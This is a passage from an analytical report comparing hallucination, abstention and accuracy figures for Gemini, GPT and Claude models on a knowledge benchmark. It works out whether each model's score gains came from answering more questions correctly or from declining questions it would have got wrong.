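| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | At most 65% | At most 22% | At least 13% | At most 63% | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Gemini shows the clearest gain in abstention. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A later listing on Jackson and colleagues' benchmark gives accuracies of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With either source's figure for Gemini 3 Pro, the two models were almost equally accurate, and nearly all of the 20-point rise in the index came from fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro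 also declined questions selectively. Gemini 3 Pro would have lost about 25 right answers per 100 questions if it had avoided as many mistakes by declining at random.

Google could have achieved this with refusal examples or with a reward that penalised mistakes. The improvement might also have come from better instruction following, because the benchmark's prompt includes an instruction to abstain when not confident. *Gemini* describes hedging data for models from 2023, so it can't show which of these applied.

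OpenAI's models changed in a similar direction. GPT-5.5 had an index of 20 and 57% accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, and Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44. Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, so its accuracy was at most about 65%. Even at 65%, more right answers would account for only about eight of the 24 points gained, and fewer wrong answers would account for the other 16 or so. Astra may have correctly answered some questions that GPT-5.5 got wrong, but the share of questions declined or partly answered also rose, from about 6% for GPT-5.5 to at least 13% for Astra.

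In 2025 Kalai and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still working to reduce confident errors, and that under its Model Spec, expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be incorrect. These statements describe what OpenAI wanted about a year before GPT-6, but not the training that produced the change.

Claude Opus 5 moved the other way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its index rose seven points above that of Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Both can be true only if it also answered many more questions correctly. If Opus 4.8 got about half of them right, Opus 5 gained roughly nine right answers and two wrong ones per 100 questions. It knew more and was also quicker to guess when it didn't know. (A later listing by Artificial Analysis gives scores that imply a rate nearer 60% for Opus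 5 at its highest effort setting.)

Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Fable 5, which left the index unchanged. If wrong answers were penalized by more than one point each, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5.

Changes this small are hard to interpret because a model's score can shift without a new version. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 an index of 40 at its launch in June and later listed it at 43. The company upgraded the grading models for its Intelligence Index in August and reported slightly higher scores, which might explain part of the difference. The scores also reflect more than one model, because Anthropic's software passes questions that trigger its safety checks to a version of Opus. At Fable 5's launch, this happened in about 8% of the Intelligence Index tasks, mostly with scientific questions.

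The step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is much larger, but the two models were scored on different versions of the benchmark, so subtracting one index from the other would be misleading. The direction is still fairly clear. Version 1.1 dropped easy questions, most of which Fable 5.1 had presumably answered correctly, so Fable 5.1's accuracy on the remaining questions would probably be below 67%, while Fable 5.2 reached 79% on version 1.1.

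On the easier set, Fable 5.2 declined or partly answered about 9% of the questions, the same share as Fable 5.1, but gave half as many wrong answers. Its hallucination rate fell by about 16 points because declined and partial answers made up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. This points mainly to a gain in knowledge.
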